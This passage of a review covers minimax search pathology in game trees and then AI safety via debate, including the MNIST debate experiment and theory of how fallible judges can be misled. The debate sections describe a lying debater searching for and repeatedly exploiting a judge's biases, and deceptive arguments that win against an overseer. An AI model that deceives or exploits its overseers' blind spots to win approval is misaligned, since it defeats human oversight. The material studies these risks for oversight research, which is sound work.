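- A position is either won or lost. There are no draws, and no positions that are slightly better than others. In Beal's model the evaluator's scores have only two values as well, so it cannot make a small mistake. Nau allowed a range of scores but kept the two outcomes.
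- The evaluator is equally good at every depth. This holds for Beal's model and for G(m,n). The board-splitting game is the exception, and there the improvement was too slow to help.

The models also assume a constant branching factor and a fixed balance between wins and losses from one level to the next. Nau suspected that most game trees have a pathological tendency but that in most games other factors override it. In 1980 he could not yet identify those factors.

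## Why chess programs gained from depth all the same, 1982–2022

Chess programs did not behave as these models predicted. Nau himself noted in 1982 that the most successful ones searched as deeply as they could, even when this meant using a faster, less accurate evaluator. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2024) lists deeper search on faster hardware among the key reasons for the success of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep search remains standard practice. Human players routinely analyse games with strong engines, and Nguyen and Ramanujan use a 20-ply search by the engine Stockfish as a stand-in for the true value of a position.

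Researchers can measure the effect of deeper search directly in endgames with few pieces, because databases record the true result of every such position. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) tested two chess endgames this way and found that deeper search did no harm overall. But *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) reports that it led to worse decisions in 5.5% to 9.2% of the chess positions. Pathology therefore does occur in chess, and its rarity needs explaining.

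### Similarity between neighbouring positions

A single move changes little on a chessboard, so a strong position tends to lead to other strong positions, and the moves available at any one point tend to be about equally good. In the board-splitting game, the two halves of a board are unrelated. Nau suspected that this difference mattered, and he tested it by changing how the board is filled while keeping the same rules and the same evaluator, which counts 1s. He assigned +1 or −1 at random to every move in the game tree and put a 1 in a square if the numbers along the path to it added up to more than zero. Squares that share most of their path then tend to have the same value.

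The table gives the chance of a correct choice with ten moves left, using the figures from Nau's 1983 paper for the new game.

| Depth of search in plies | Independent squares | Related squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 66.6% | 93.9% |
| 4 | 65.8% | 96.0% |
| 6 | 65.0% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 98.8% |

The pathology did not return when each cut made more pieces. With five-way cuts and seven moves left, searching five plies deep instead of one raised the rate of correct choices from 96.9% to 99.8%, whereas the same change had lowered the rate on the independent board.

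In Beal's two-move tree, small errors grow by a factor of 1.53 over two plies. This factor is twice the share of won positions that have only one winning move. That share falls if moves from the same position tend to have the same outcome. Once it is below half, the factor is below 1 and small errors shrink on the way up. Beal tried a change of this sort in 1982 by adding positions whose moves all had the same value, and Zuckerman and colleagues report that his results agreed with Nau's.

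According to *Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009), Pearl accepted that enough similarity removes pathology but argued that real games do not have enough. Nau's new game is also easy, since a program that looks one ply ahead already chooses correctly 92% of the time. Nguyen and Ramanujan found an extreme case in a later model, in which every wrong move worsens the player's position by a fixed amount. In that model, a program that looks one ply ahead and averages the results of many random games from each position it reaches chooses almost perfectly, so deeper search can improve its choices very little.

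### Early endings and recognised wins

Pearl himself attributed the gains to the fact that real games can end early. A chess program that searches deeper finds more checkmates, and their scores are exact. He called such early endings *traps*. A program with traps in its tree does not need an evaluator that improves by more than half at every level, because the exact scores near the search limit make up for the errors elsewhere. Pearl showed that if every position in a pathological tree has a high enough chance of ending the game, the pathology disappears.

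The board-splitting game has no early endings. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, a 1985 conference paper put online in 2013, Abramson (2013) argued that it doesn't need any. A trap matters because its score is exact, and a program can also give an exact score to an unfinished game if it recognises a forced win. For instance, a full row of 1s is a win for the player who cuts horizontally, because that player can always keep the row and the opponent can only shorten it. Likewise, a full column of 0s is a win for the other player. A diagonal of 1s is a win for the player who cuts horizontally if that player moves last.

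Abramson added these three patterns to the evaluator that counts 1s. For each size of board, he generated 100 random games and set a player who looked further ahead against one who saw only the next move. In every case where the plain count was pathological, the version with patterns was not. The patterns also helped where the count had not been pathological. In a game of 12 moves, the player who could see ten of them won 66 games out of 100 with the plain count and 90 with the patterns. (The patterns favour the side that moves last, so part of that gain may have nothing to do with depth.)

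In a companion paper, *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, Abramson reported that the new evaluator recognised fewer wins than Pearl's threshold requires and still avoided pathology. Either the threshold is too strict or the patterns help in some further way. He also tried to prove that a program that ignores such wins becomes less likely to choose them as it searches deeper. The formulas in the 1985 paper do not support this, so the experiments are the better evidence. Under those formulas, for a program that picks arbitrarily among moves, with two-way cuts, the chance of a missed win is at most 25% at the search limit, at most 6% two plies higher and under 1% two plies above that.

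Evidence from Kalah, a game that people play, counts against the idea that early endings protect minimax. Players move stones around a row of holes and try to capture the most, and the game ends at once if a player has no move. *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching* (Chi and Nau, 2013), another paper from the 1980s, compared minimax with Pearl's product rule on a small board, with and without early endings. The comparison counted only pairs of games in which one rule won from both sides of the same starting board. With early endings, the product rule did significantly better at four of the six depths tested. Without them, minimax did significantly better at five of the six, winning between 58% and 84% of the decided pairs. If early endings protected minimax, removing them should have hurt it. However, the experiment compared two rules at equal depth, not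 shallow search with deep search, so it does not directly refute Pearl.

### Scores on a finer scale

Luštrek, Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams questioned Beal's use of an evaluator that can return only "win" or "loss". In their model, positions have real numbers as true values, and the evaluator adds random noise of the same size at every depth. Luštrek reports in *Pathology in heuristic search* that this model is not pathological, although it is otherwise equivalent to Beal's.

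Chess programs gained from depth because a move changes a position's value by only a limited amount. If the game is roughly even now, positions a few plies away are close to even too, but positions further down can be clearly won or lost. Suppose the evaluator's error has a standard deviation of one pawn. It will mistake a position that is half a pawn in White's favour for one in Black's favour about 31% of the time, but if White is three pawns ahead, it will make that mistake only about 0.1% of the time. The evaluator is no more precise at greater depth, but it confuses wins with losses less often, and Luštrek found that this was enough to offset the growth in errors that Beal had calculated.

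Luštrek also explains how taking the maximum can reduce noise. If the evaluator underrates the best move, another move's score may be high enough to compensate. For two moves of equal value whose scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one pawn, the higher score has a standard deviation of only 0.83 pawns. It is also 0.56 pawns too high on average, but this doesn't affect the program's choice of move if all the scores it compares are too high by about the same amount.

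In 2005, Aleksander Sadikov, Bratko and Igor Kononenko studied the chess endgame of king and rook against king and found that a deeper search could give less accurate scores yet better decisions. As Wilson and colleagues describe the explanation, the scores of all positions at the search limit have a similar bias, so the positions stay in the same order. Nau's theorem had ruled out this explanation only for trees with independent errors.

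A finer scale helps only if it has enough possible scores, because minimax discards the highest and lowest as it goes. An evaluator with few possible scores may be down to two after a few plies, and Beal's model then applies again. This happens faster when there are more moves per position. Researchers disagreed about whether the number of scores mattered at all. Zuckerman and colleagues report that Pearl, Bratko and Gams concluded in the 1980s that using more than two did not prevent pathology, but that Anton Scheucher and Hermann Kaindl later found in simulations that it sharply reduced the error of deep search. Luštrek's later work may reconcile these findings. The number of scores needed grows exponentially with the branching factor if the values of sibling moves are independent, but a modest number is enough if the values are similar, and chess evaluators have thousands of possible scores.

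### Putting the explanations together

In a 2010 paper, Nau and colleagues varied three properties of artificial game trees: the number of moves per position (the branching factor), the similarity between nearby positions, and the number of different scores the evaluator can return. They measured the degree of pathology at depth d by dividing the rate of correct decisions at that depth by the rate one ply deeper, so a value above 1 means the extra ply made decisions worse. Pathology was more common and more severe when there were more moves per position, nearby positions were less similar, and the evaluator had fewer possible scores.

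The 2010 paper treats two other suggestions as special cases of similarity. Nau showed in 1983 that a pathological game can stop being pathological if players can reach the same position by different routes, as they often can in chess. Bratko and Gams found that minimax reduces error if enough positions at a given level have reliable scores.

Real games followed these trends. A version of Kalah with a large enough branching factor was pathological throughout. It was the first real game found to be so, though the researchers had changed the rules so that every position offered the same number of moves. In the 8-puzzle, a one-player sliding-tile puzzle, deeper search made decisions worse in 19.7% of positions.

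Similarity has the broadest support, since it removes pathology in Nau's games and in several later models. But Luštrek's noise model avoids pathology without assuming any dependence between moves, so similarity is not always necessary. The three-factor account is also better at ranking games than at predicting what will happen in a particular one. Zuckerman and colleagues note that there is still no procedure for deciding whether a given game is pathological.

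### Random scores at the leaves

All of these explanations require an evaluator whose scores reflect something about the game. But in 1994, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Beal and Martin Smith demonstrated that searching deeper improves a chess program's play even when the scores at the leaves are random.

The likely reason is *mobility*, the number of moves a side has available. In a two-ply search with random scores, the program rates each of its moves by the lowest score among the opponent's replies, and a move that allows fewer replies has fewer chances of a very low score. If one move leaves the opponent 5 replies and another leaves 30, the lowest of the 35 scores will fall in the larger group 30 times out of 35, so the program chooses the restrictive move 86% of the time. On the third ply the program's own options count as well, since the highest of many random scores is usually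 higher than the highest of a few. Minimax thus turns random scores into a rough measure of which side has more freedom, and in chess that side usually stands better. Shannon's formula counted mobility directly, adding 0.1 for every legal move.

Part of what a chess program gains from depth may come from the shape of the tree, however accurate its evaluator is. The standard models of pathology cannot produce this benefit, because they give every position the same number of moves.

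### Backing up probabilities

While some researchers looked for the reason minimax works in chess, others tried to replace it. In Nau's 1983 contest, the product rule did only slightly better than minimax. In *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax*, presented at the same 1985 conference as Abramson's work, Nau, Purdom and Tzeng (2013) show that the contest understated the difference, because on most boards one side won whichever rule it used. They excluded those boards and added a third rule, "average propagation", whose values lie between those of the other two.

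| Depth of search in plies | Decided pairs won by the product rule against minimax | Decided pairs won by the average rule against minimax |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.9% | 56.6% |
| 3 | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| 4 | 55.9% | 63.7% |
| 5 | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| 6 | 61.4% | 73.3% |
| 7 | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 77.4% |

The argument for a compromise is that minimax would be right if the program's evaluation of a position never changed, and the product rule would be right if the program made one move on uncertain estimates and played perfectly from then on. A real program falls between these two cases because its estimates improve as the game goes on but don't become exact.

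The advantage did not hold in every game. On boards with related squares the differences were small, and minimax beat the product rule at some depths. In another family of board-splitting games, minimax beat both alternatives once the players had an evaluator suited to the game. A student at the University of Maryland also found that minimax did markedly better than either alternative in Othello.

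Chi and Nau offered a way to predict which rule will do better. Suppose that the evaluator scores move m at least as high as move n, but m actually loses. They called the chance that n wins in such a case the *rate of heuristic flaw*. For a position with these two moves, the chance of a win is

P(m wins) + P(m loses) × (rate of heuristic flaw).

If the rate is near zero, the second term is close to zero too, and the position is worth as much as its best-looking move, which is the minimax rule. If the two moves are independent, m losing does not change n's chances, and the formula becomes the product rule. Similar moves keep the rate low, because if the better-looking move loses, the other probably loses too. The estimated rate was 0.230 for Kalah without early endings, 0.263 for the ordinary game and 0.295 for a version without extra turns. Minimax did best against the product rule in the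 version with the lowest rate and lost to it at every depth in the version with the highest. Three variants of one small game, usually with a branching factor of only 2 or 3, are weak evidence for a general rule.

The alternatives were still impractical for chess, because neither allows alpha-beta pruning. Nau and his co-authors thought them more promising for backgammon, where dice make deep search impractical anyway.

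### Stopping where depth hurts

Wilson and colleagues proposed keeping minimax but preventing it from replacing good scores with worse ones. They began with a one-ply search over two moves, in which the evaluator misjudges each position independently with probability e. The chance that the backed-up score is wrong depends on how many of the moves really win.

| True situation of the player to move | Chance of a wrong backed-up score | With e = 10% |
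|---|---|---|
| Both moves win | e² | 1% |
| One move wins | e(1 − e) | 9% |
| Both moves lose | 1 − (1 − e)² | 19% |

The backed-up score is less reliable than the evaluator's own score for the position only in the last case. Every game that both sides can win contains such positions, where looking one ply further makes the score worse. These positions do not make the whole game pathological. If each of the two losing moves leads to a position where both of the opponent's replies win, a two-ply search reduces the error to 2%.

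Their algorithm, *error-minimizing minimax*, calculates an error rate for each score. At every position it compares the backed-up score with the evaluator's direct score and keeps the more reliable one. In their example, the program has two moves and the evaluator is wrong 10% of the time. After the first move, both of the opponent's replies lead to leaves scored as wins for the program. The backed-up score is therefore a win, with a 19% chance of error. The direct score is also a win but has only a 10% chance of error, so the algorithm keeps that one. After the second move, one reply leads to a leaf scored as a win and the other to a leaf scored as a loss. The backed-up score is a loss, with a 9% chance of error, so the algorithm keeps it over the direct score. It then scores the starting position as a win. This is wrong only if the first move's score is wrong and the second's is right,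 which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.91, or 9.1%. With ordinary minimax, the chance of error would have been 17.3%.

Zuckerman and colleagues tested the new algorithm on 5,000 board-splitting games of 11 moves, with an artificial evaluator that was wrong 20% of the time. Minimax got worse with depth. At seven plies the new algorithm made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax, although its accuracy fell slightly between seven plies and nine. They attributed the drop to the fact that the algorithm has to guess which of the three situations it is in, using only the evaluator's output. When they gave it the true situations, the drop disappeared.

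They then mixed independent and related squares in varying proportions. With the artificial evaluator, error-minimizing minimax did better than minimax on every mixture. With a more realistic evaluator, based on the balance of winning squares, it did better only when about half or more of the squares were independent. In a modified Kalah, it won more games than minimax at every depth tested, with 10,000 random games for each depth.

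In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, the product rule itself became pathological when the evaluator's errors were artificial, while the new algorithm did not. With the natural evaluator, for which the product rule had been designed, it slightly outperformed the new algorithm.

These contests gave both sides the same depth, which favored the new method. It needs the error rates of leaves that alpha-beta pruning would skip, so in a timed game it would search less deeply than an ordinary program. It also requires an estimate of how often its evaluator is wrong, and the Kalah experiment used a rate of 20%, found by trial and error. The biggest problem is that the calculation assumes independent errors. An evaluator that misjudges a position will often misjudge the positions that follow from it, in which case agreement between its scores for those positions is weaker evidence than the calculation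 implies.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Many newer game programs do not search to a fixed depth at all. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which became famous through the Go program AlphaGo, adds positions to its tree one at a time and spends more effort on promising moves. Its most common form, UCT, starts from the top each time and follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average score found so far below the move, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the number of visits to the position it starts from. The second term favours moves that the program has seldom tried, and the constant c sets how strongly. On reaching a new position, the program scores it and adds the score to the averages all the way up. It therefore backs up averages where minimax backs up extremes, and one might expect it to escape the problem.

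In 2022, Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that it can behave in the same way. They invented a family of *critical win-loss games*. When the player to move is losing, every move loses. When the player to move is winning, one randomly selected move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the *critical rate*. At γ = 0 no move is a mistake, and at γ = 1 every winning position has exactly one winning move.

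They proved that UCT is pathological at γ = 1 if c is large enough, even with an evaluator that is never wrong. A large c makes the program try all moves about equally, so it averages over whole levels of the tree. With two moves per position, the share of won positions beneath a winning move differs from the share beneath a losing move by 100 percentage points at the start, 50 after one ply, 25 after two and 0.1 after ten. Each additional level brings the averages closer together, until the program can no longer distinguish the moves. The theorem requires c ≥ √(N³ / (2 ln N)), where N is now the total number of positions searched. This bound is very high, about 330 for a search of only 100 positions.

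In experiments the effect appeared at much lower values. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games, each 50 moves long, for every combination of settings and let UCT add between 10 and 100,000 positions to its tree. To make the evaluator realistic, they sampled its scores from those Stockfish gives to won and lost chess positions. At γ = 1, more search led to worse decisions whatever the branching factor, the value of c or the evaluator. At γ = 0.9 this happened mainly when the branching factor and c were high, and at γ = 0.5 it almost never did. UCT showed few signs of the effect in board-splitting games, the classic example of the effect in minimax, though these games were fairly small because the tree has to fit in memory.

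Ordinary minimax with alpha-beta pruning was also pathological in the new games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. A high critical rate means that moves from the same position often have opposite results, so this result fits the finding about similarity. It fits the finding about fine-grained scores less well, because the pathology appeared even though the evaluator used a fine scale. Nguyen and Ramanujan suggest that the shape of the error distribution matters as well as the number of possible scores, and that the normal distribution used in earlier models was too simple.

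They also measured critical rates in chess, using roughly 20,000 positions for each combination of game stage and style of play. In about 40% to 50% of the positions, more than nine out of ten of the alternative moves changed the winner according to Stockfish. These rates would put much of chess in the range where their own games are pathological, but the rates are probably too high. The researchers counted any score above zero as a win and any score below it as a loss, with no draws, so in a balanced position a move that loses a fraction of a pawn can count as losing the game. They did not test UCT on chess itself, and left open whether it shows the same pathology in any real game.

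## Debate as a game tree scored by a judge, 2018–2019

The rules of chess determine the value of a final position, and a program needs an evaluator only because it cannot search all the way to the end of the game. In a debate about where to go on vacation, every line of argument ends in a judge's opinion, however long the debate runs. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that such a game could still lead to true answers if both debaters play it well enough.

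### The proposal

The proposal for debate began from the difficulty of supervising a model as its tasks get harder. A person can demonstrate some tasks for the model to copy. Other tasks are too hard to demonstrate, but the person can still recognise a good result. With even harder tasks, the result may have a flaw that the person would never notice, so a second model has to point it out. The person may then be unable to tell whether the alleged flaw is real, so the first model has to reply. A debate continues this exchange until the person can decide.

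The debaters can be two copies of one model, which learns from the judge's verdicts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned from games against itself in much the same way. Debates are necessary only during training, and afterwards the model can answer questions directly. Neither debater has an assigned side, and both may give the same answer, so the rules don't force anyone to lie. A debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case to win, even if the opponent has made several points.

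The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this is true, the best strategy for both debaters would be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that self-play would lead to something close to that strategy. They treated the claim as an empirical one that might hold in some settings and fail in others. Later that year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed as open questions whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to check and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

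Irving and colleagues compared debate to Go. If AlphaZero recommends a move, a novice can't tell whether it is good. But a second copy can play a countermove, the first can answer it, and so on until the game ends. The novice then only has to count the score. The comparison makes debate look easier to judge than it is, because anyone who can count will score a finished game of Go correctly.

### Optimal debate and PSPACE

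To find out what debate could achieve in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. H reads the question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 for "true" or 0 for "false".

On its own, H can decide only the problems in the class P, which are those that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Now let a single model, Alice, offer a piece of evidence x for H to check. The answer is "true" when

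∃x H(q, x) = 1,

which reads "there exists an x such that H accepts". This gives the class NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. Next, add an opponent, Bob, who sees x and picks a reply y to make H reject. Alice can win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

or "there exists an x such that, for all y, H accepts". Each further statement adds another "exists" or "for all", in alternation.

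If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the problems debate can solve are those in PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues' theorem states that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps if the description of each state stays small. The proof is short because a textbook theorem already expresses every PSPACE problem as an alternating formula of this type. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that Chandra and co-authors had the idea of all-powerful provers and a polynomial-time verifier as early as 1981.

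The formula is the minimax rule in different notation. H returns only 0 or 1, so "there exists" takes the highest verdict available and "for all" takes the lowest:

max over x of [ min over y of H(q, x, y) ] = 1.

Optimal play therefore yields the minimax value of the tree whose leaves carry H's verdicts, right or wrong. This value matches the truth only because the theorem lets us choose H freely, and the chosen H never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they had modelled judges as "limited but free of error". They also gave the debaters unlimited computing power, an assumption that later work on very long arguments had to drop.

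### What one wrong leaf does

One of their examples is a debate about how many primes there are up to some limit. There are six up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. Bob picks the half he disputes, and she divides the count for that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claims for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
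|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. The judge has checked one number out of 16. If the range went up to 2^60, or about 10^18, the debate would need only 60 such steps. If Alice had claimed six and split that count correctly, Bob would have found nothing to dispute.

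Now suppose the judge believes 15 is prime and is right about the other 15 numbers. Alice can claim seven and defend it against every challenge. If she claims six, Bob leads the debate to 15 and wins. Optimal play gives the judge's count of primes. So a judge who is right about 94% of the leaves gets this question wrong every time, because the debaters take the debate to the leaf that decides it.

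Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a general definition in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. A judge *validates* a set of answers if, for every question, the answer in the set is the only one a debater can defend against all replies. A judge can validate at most one set, and the definition does not require the answers in it to be true.

### The MNIST experiment

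Irving and colleagues tested debate in a game that a computer could search, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. One debater argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both see the whole image, but the judge, a neural network, sees only the four or six pixels that the debaters take turns revealing. They may reveal only nonzero pixels, which belong to the digit. They cannot misreport a pixel, but they can choose pixels that mislead the judge.

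The researchers trained the judge in advance to recognise digits from random nonzero pixels. It was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. They then kept it fixed, since training it alongside the debaters would have required knowing the true answer during the game.

In the main version of the game, the liar has to *precommit* by naming the false digit before anyone reveals a pixel. At the end, the judge compares only its scores for the two named digits. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss for the honest player if any lie won. Without precommitment, the judge picks the highest-scoring of all ten digits, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong.

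The debaters chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, with 10,000 *rollouts* per move. Each rollout goes down the tree to a leaf, where the judge scores the revealed pixels. The experiment was therefore a tree search with a fallible evaluator, like those in game research. The table shows how often the honest debater won.

| Pixels | Who moves first | Without precommitment | With precommitment |
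|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With precommitment, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. To reduce noise from the search, the researchers averaged three games for each lie. Without averaging, accuracy with debate was 83.8% and 87.7%.

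Here the search reduced the evaluator's errors. Irving and colleagues suggested that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. The leaves of one tree are also closely related, since they all show parts of the same digit, and in games deeper search tends to help when neighbouring positions are similar. But the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of depth. The six-pixel judge was better than the four-pixel judge even without a debate, and about the same share of its errors survived debate (27%, compared with 29% for four pixels).

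The results without precommitment are weaker but arguably the fairer comparison with the unaided judge, who also has to choose among all ten digits. With four pixels and the honest debater moving first, debate raised the judge's accuracy only from 48.2% to 51.0%. A liar who hasn't named a digit can wait to see which pixels are revealed and then pick the false digit that fits them best, so the honest debater has to guard against all nine false digits at once. Precommitment also cuts the advantage of moving second, from 17 percentage points to 3 with four pixels and from 14 to 3 with six.

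The judge's errors on random pixels were spread fairly evenly over the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought the ban on revealing black pixels was probably responsible, because without it an honest debater could refute an 8 by showing black where an 8 would have white. Whatever the cause, the liar's search found this weakness in the judge and used it repeatedly. A human judge's biases could give a liar the same opportunity.

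The debaters in this experiment could also consult the real judge 10,000 times before every move, which would not be possible with a human judge, and they could not make false statements. In an informal follow-up game, people played all three roles and the debaters could say anything they liked. Both debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. For example, Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to claim that the photograph shows a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green just above or below the spot. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice reveals. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they ran no formal trials.

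### One path instead of a tree

With 30 options at every turn and six plies, alpha-beta pruning has to examine at least 53,999 leaves, while a debate with the same options and six statements produces one. Debate is not a better pruning method, though, because a judge who sees one leaf has to trust that each debater passed over only statements that would have served it worse. Alpha-beta search proves the value of the root even if both players are incompetent.

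If a debater chooses badly, the debate can end at a misleading leaf even when the judge scores that leaf correctly. In the earlier nine-leaf tree, an opponent who overlooks the reply to B worth 3 may choose the one worth 8, and anyone who sees only that leaf will think B is the best move. Irving and colleagues therefore described one path between strong debaters as *evidence* about the whole tree. They compared the judge to an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game and concludes that the winner is probably the better player.

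Keeping to one path also requires a strict rule that a debater who changes their argument loses. In the vacation debate, if Alice responds to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. People discussing a trip would find this rule odd, but without it the debate would spread over many branches and become too long to judge.

The debaters must still search the tree. In a six-pixel MNIST game, the judge decides from one leaf, while the debaters use 60,000 rollouts. Playing three games for each of nine lies takes about 1.6 million rollouts for every image and order of play. Debaters that argue in ordinary language can search too. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes a system that prepares for a debate by building a tree of likely attacks and defences. The system scores each of its own claims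 by minimax to a fixed depth, so such a debater adds its own leaf errors to the judge's.

The judge has little to read when the debaters are perfect. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation made of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its two inputs and its output, which takes at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a calculation with s gates, or 23 bits for a million gates. Misreading any of those bits could reverse the verdict.

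In the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) estimated that a debating model has perhaps 2^1000 possible strategies, far too many for the standard algorithms for solving games. In the accompanying paper, *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) assumed that a model can always find the best reply to its opponent's past play. In general, the model still can't learn good strategies efficiently with this ability alone. It can if random noise is added when calculating the best reply, and the work then grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies, which is about 1,000 for 2^1000 strategies.

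Lechner and colleagues studied debaters who start out not knowing the judge and must learn from the verdicts. They constructed a case in which two opposing debaters may answer half of all questions wrongly, while two who cooperate to learn what the judge accepts make at most one mistake. They also showed that if the best cooperating debaters would make d mistakes with a faultless judge, k wrong verdicts during learning can raise that number in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from k errors, the extra mistakes grow roughly in proportion to k alone. A judge's errors at the leaves during training can therefore cause many mistakes in other debates.

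### The turn limit as a horizon

In the vacation debate, the answer that looks better changes with every statement. After two statements, Bali looks better because it is warmer. The third statement, about the passport, favors Alaska, and the fourth, about the expedited service, favors Bali again. A turn limit at any of these points would produce the same error as a chess search that stops halfway through an exchange of queens, because the debater who speaks last can raise an objection that the opponent has no turn left to answer.

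Irving and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles quiescence search. The debate should continue until one debater resigns because they no longer believe another statement would change the judge's mind. The debaters decide when to stop because the judge may have forgotten about passports and feel certain after the second statement. This rule is better than quiescence search in one way, because a debater can continue with any statement that would change the verdict, whereas quiescence search follows only captures.

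However, arguments, unlike captures in chess, may not run out. A losing debater in a zero-sum game also has little reason to concede. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in a forum essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, arguing that a beaten debater who still has something convincing to say does better to say it and hope the debate ends there. Demski proposed taking two points from a debater whose statement is refuted and giving only one to the debater who refutes it, so that conceding would sometimes be the better choice.

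In the discussion that followed, another researcher, Rohin Shah, argued that the scoring matters less than whether arguments come to an end. If every dishonest argument has a refutation and all lines of argument run out before the turn limit, the liar eventually has no convincing reply left. Honesty is then the only *equilibrium*, meaning the only way of playing in which neither debater would gain by changing strategy. But if every honest argument also has a dishonest reply that convinces the judge, the last speaker may win regardless of the truth, and no scoring rule based on the judge's opinion can favour honesty. Demski largely accepted this, though he still hoped honest replies would be easier to find during training.

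Irving and colleagues noted that one can test for the problem by asking the judge's opinion after each statement. If every statement near the end still reverses the judge's opinion, the debate isn't working.

### Admitting ignorance

Some questions will be too hard to settle within the limit, however well the debaters play. A chess program must score every leaf, even one partway through a series of captures, but Irving and colleagues proposed letting a debater answer that the question cannot be settled. The judge should reward this answer if the debater can justify it.

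Suppose the question is who will win a certain game with best play, and the debate has room for only 100 moves. Alice says that 100 moves are too few to tell. The two then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the question could be settled and Alice was wrong. If she survives, she has shown that the result depends on longer lines of play.

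The paper illustrates the idea with two small trees, each with some lines three moves long. The debate allows only two moves, and the question is whether the tree's minimax value is at most 4. In one tree, the minimising player can reach a leaf worth 4 or 2 within two moves, which proves the claim regardless of the longer lines. In the other tree, the true value is 5. The maximising player heads for a three-move line, and the minimising player can avoid it only by going to a leaf worth 10, which is worse for them. The debate stops before the end of the long line, so "not settled" is the correct answer.

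In effect, this rule allows a leaf to remain unscored, and the question becomes whether its score could change the result. Alpha-beta pruning applies the same test to the leaves it skips. But the judge needs the right standard for accepting a plea of ignorance. If the judge accepts it too easily, debaters will plead ignorance on every question, and the designers will notice. They may not notice the opposite failure, in which a debater should have admitted ignorance but the opponent could not show it.

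### When optimal debaters still mislead the judge

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) modeled mathematically how far limited debates can stray from the truth. They defined *debate error* as the distance between the winning answer and the true one, and called a debate *truth-promoting* if this error is zero whenever both debaters play optimally.

They worked mainly with a simplified version inspired by the MNIST game. The world consists of a long list of *features*, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a quantity that depends on some of them, also between 0 and 1. The debaters give their answers and then take turns revealing one feature at a time, N features each. They can't misreport a feature. The judge knows how likely every possible world is, updates correctly on each feature, and ends with an estimate of the quantity. The debater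 whose answer is closer to this estimate does better. If the debater with the higher answer speaks first, optimal play leads to the estimate

max over i₁ of [ min over i₂ of [ … min over i₂ₙ of f̂ ] ],

where i₁, i₂ and so on are the features they choose to reveal, the last of them at turn 2N, and f̂ is the judge's estimate after the last one. This is the minimax value again, with f̂ as the evaluator. If the debater with the lower answer speaks first, min and max change places, and the result is at least as high. Kovařík and Carey proved that, when a coin toss decides who speaks first, the optimal answers are exactly those between the two values.

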